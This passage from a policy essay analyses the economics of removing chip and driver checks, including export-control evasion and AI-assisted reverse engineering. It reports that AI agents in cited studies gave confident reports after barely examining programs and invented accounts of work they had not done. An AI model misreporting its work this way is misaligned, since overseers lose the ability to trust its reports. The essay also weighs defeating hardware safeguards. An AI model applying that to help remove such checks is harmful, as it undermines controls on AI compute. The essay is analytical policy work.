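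Export controls target a different sort of owner. A buyer of smuggled chips has already accepted the legal risk and has no official support to lose. If its own government approves, it may never be penalized. There are many such buyers. CSIS cites analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips, deliberately downgraded for export, have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. It also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. Buyers who can organize purchases on that scale can presumably also hire a few programmers to remove a driver check.

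Buyers have also done harder technical work than patching a driver. O'Gara and colleagues cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres, which takes physical labour on every card. They also mention customers who breached Nvidia's terms by linking large numbers of gaming cards to train AI models. These buyers wanted AI computing badly enough to do this despite the labour or the contract terms.

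States can do even more, because they can pay for laboratories and specialists. CSIS also reports the criticism that a state controlling its own networks could interfere with location checks that rely on them.

The CUDA certificate would apply to people who run open-weight models, many of whom own the same GeForce cards as the people who patched Nvidia's drivers. The fifth premise needs no comparison in this case because the two groups overlap. Some could have a weaker motive to bypass the certificate, since not everyone who wants to record several video streams also wants an AI model without safeguards.

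### When removal pays

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Removing a check pays when

*N*(*v* − *c*) > *F* + *pL*

Here *N* is the number of cards, *v* is what the owner gains per card by removing the check, and *c* is the cost of applying the change to each card. *F* is the fixed cost of working out how to remove the check, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is the loss if caught. The left side grows with the number of cards, while *F* stays the same.

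The table applies this to a community of hobbyists and to an operator with 10,000 data-centre cards. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Hobbyist community | Operator, little enforcement | Operator, strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards (*N*) | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Gain per card (*v*) | $30 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost per card (*c*) | $5 | $100 | $100 |
| Total gain, *N*(*v* − *c*) | $500,000 | $49 million | $49 million |
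| Fixed cost (*F*) | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chance of being caught (*p*) | About 0 | 2% | 30% |
| Loss if caught (*L*) | Negligible | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total cost, *F* + *pL* | $10,000 | $5 million | $61 million |
| Does removal pay? | Yes | Yes | No |

Together, the hobbyists gain 50 times what they spend, and would break even with 400 cards. But the inequality treats them as a single decision-maker, while the volunteer who spends $10,000 worth of time on the patch gains only $25 from using it. Volunteers must have had other reasons, such as enjoying the problem or wanting to be useful. Those reasons can run out, which fits the keylase project's trouble in finding maintainers. A company that owns all 10,000 cards keeps the whole gain and can pay someone to do the work.

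With these figures, the operator's decision depends almost entirely on *p* and *L*. Removal stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught passes 24%. Suppose the operator can be caught only if staff disclose the removal, and each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of talking. If five people know, the chance that at least one talks is about 10%, and removal is worthwhile. If 14 people know, the chance is nearly 25%, and it is not. A company that could limit the secret to a few trusted engineers would therefore face much less risk than one whose whole operations team had to know.

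For an operator whose government protects it, *pL* is close to zero regardless of laws elsewhere. Removing the check is then worthwhile as long as *F* is below $49 million, and analysing a driver check is very unlikely to cost that much.

The remaining option is to raise *c*, the cost of removing the check from each card. Nvidia's host restrictions had a low *c*, since after the first analysis an owner only had to run a patch or change a setting. If removing a check took $6,000 of laboratory work on each card, the operator would lose $1,000 a card, and owning more cards would increase the loss. This is the economic case for putting the check on the chip, where an attack may have to be repeated card by card. Some operators could still find removal worthwhile, because a high enough *v* justifies a high *c*. The assembly lines for consumer cards show that some buyers were willing to pay for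 work on each card.

Moving a check off the host need not be expensive. CSIS estimates that a firmware update enabling rapid location checks would cost under $1 million, and that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The highest first-year total is just over a quarter of what the hypothetical operator would gain by removing a driver check.

### Cheaper reverse engineering

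AI systems may be lowering *F*. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two small compiled programs that 48 people had already analysed in an earlier study. They scored each answer on the same seven-point scale of understanding and compared the models with the ten people who did best on each program.

| | Score, first program | Score, second program | Average time |
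|---|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 | 75 and 47 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | About 11 minutes for each program, averaged over the three models |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | |

The other six models did considerably worse, and some runs produced a confident report after barely looking at the program. Kimi K3's result matters most for governance because its parameters are public, so an operator could run it without the developer seeing what it was doing.

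When Doria and colleagues also replaced the reconstructed code with the original source code, the three leading commercial models they tested showed no statistically significant improvement in their scores. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it suggests that selling software only in compiled form hides less from these models than one might expect, at least for small programs.

Drivers are large programs. The best models fetched code from all over the program and seldom went back to it, so they had to hold a lot of code in memory at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs to see whether this approach would scale. Between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs, depending on the group, did not fit in even a million tokens (word fragments). An agent looking for one check would not need to read a whole driver, but it would need a better way to find the right part.

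Password-checking puzzles are closer to the task of removing a restriction. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave agents five minutes and three attempts to find an input that a small program would accept. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 programs generated for the test, none longer than 54 lines of source code, but only 3 of 8 puzzles that people had written and published. Results like these depend heavily on the choice of programs, and *Reveree* (2026), a study of how such agents fail, criticizes the solve rate as too coarse a measure.

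Commercial software is also often obfuscated. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) predicts that agents will probably fail on protected commercial programs, citing research in which two common techniques each cut the success rate of decompilation, the reconstruction of readable code, by more than 70%. Quarkslab's results are less reassuring for vendors. It asked agents to recover text hidden in programs with increasing levels of protection, and they were taking about 45 minutes on average when it set its time limit. The agents never undid the obfuscation, but ran the relevant parts of the program and observed the output, or found another shortcut. Several invented accounts of work they had not done.

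False reports of success matter less to someone removing a restriction that blocks a function, because they can see whether the function works. A check that silently sends reports gives no such confirmation, so the owner might believe it was gone while it was still running. For similar reasons, Quarkslab recommends that protected software respond to tampering with a plausible wrong answer, which gives an agent nothing to test its work against.

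Defenders can use AI too. In April 2026, engineers at the software company Elastic spent a week studying how cheaply they could build obfuscation aimed at Claude Opus 4.6. They expected the makers of obfuscation tools to adapt, but thought reverse engineering had never been so accessible.

The most persuasive evidence comes from finished projects. Humphries, in *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, used an AI coding agent to work out the encrypted, undocumented protocol that Apple's AirPort routers use for their settings, and to produce a replacement for Apple's program that worked on six router models. He estimates that repeating the work this way would take four to five days of human effort, and he would have expected it to take months without AI. It still needed billions of tokens and a good deal of human judgement, mostly to decide what to test. The developer of the image editor Paint.NET,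 quoted by the software writer Simon Willison, credits Claude with a rewrite of a proprietary Windows graphics library, though nobody has thoroughly reviewed most of the code. Projects like these make it more plausible that an owner could replace a vendor's driver, including its checks, as Tiny Corp has done for some uses.

In the illustrative example, a tenfold fall in *F* would hardly affect the large operator, which would save $900,000 on a decision worth tens of millions. It would matter far more to small groups such as the hobbyists, who would break even with 40 cards instead of 400. A restriction that only a few dozen people wanted to remove might therefore no longer be safe from removal. AI could also reduce the maintenance that wore out the volunteers, because adapting an old patch to a new driver is a smaller task than finding the check.

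Signed firmware is different because an owner who understands it perfectly still can't sign an altered copy. AI may make it easier to read. In *No Spec, No Problem*, Aznarez and Borgogno describe how their security firm used AI to recover the instruction set of an undocumented processor and then read its firmware, which used to take months. Humphries makes the same distinction between understanding and authority for household devices. If the vendor holds the necessary credentials, or a remote server requires attestation, analysis can't give the owner the authority they lack.

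AI could still help an attacker find a flaw in the code that checks the signature. Anthropic, which sells such models and so has an interest in their reputation, says the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have "all dropped dramatically". Suppose finding a usable flaw in a chip's firmware once cost $80 million. The operator in the example, with $49 million to gain, would not have tried. If the cost fell to $8 million, it would try unless the chance of being caught deterred it. A fall in *F* therefore matters more for a firmware check than for a driver check, which a large operator could already afford to remove. Chip makers can use the same models to look for flaws before they ship the firmware, and if the chip refused outdated firmware, they could also repair the flaws they missed.
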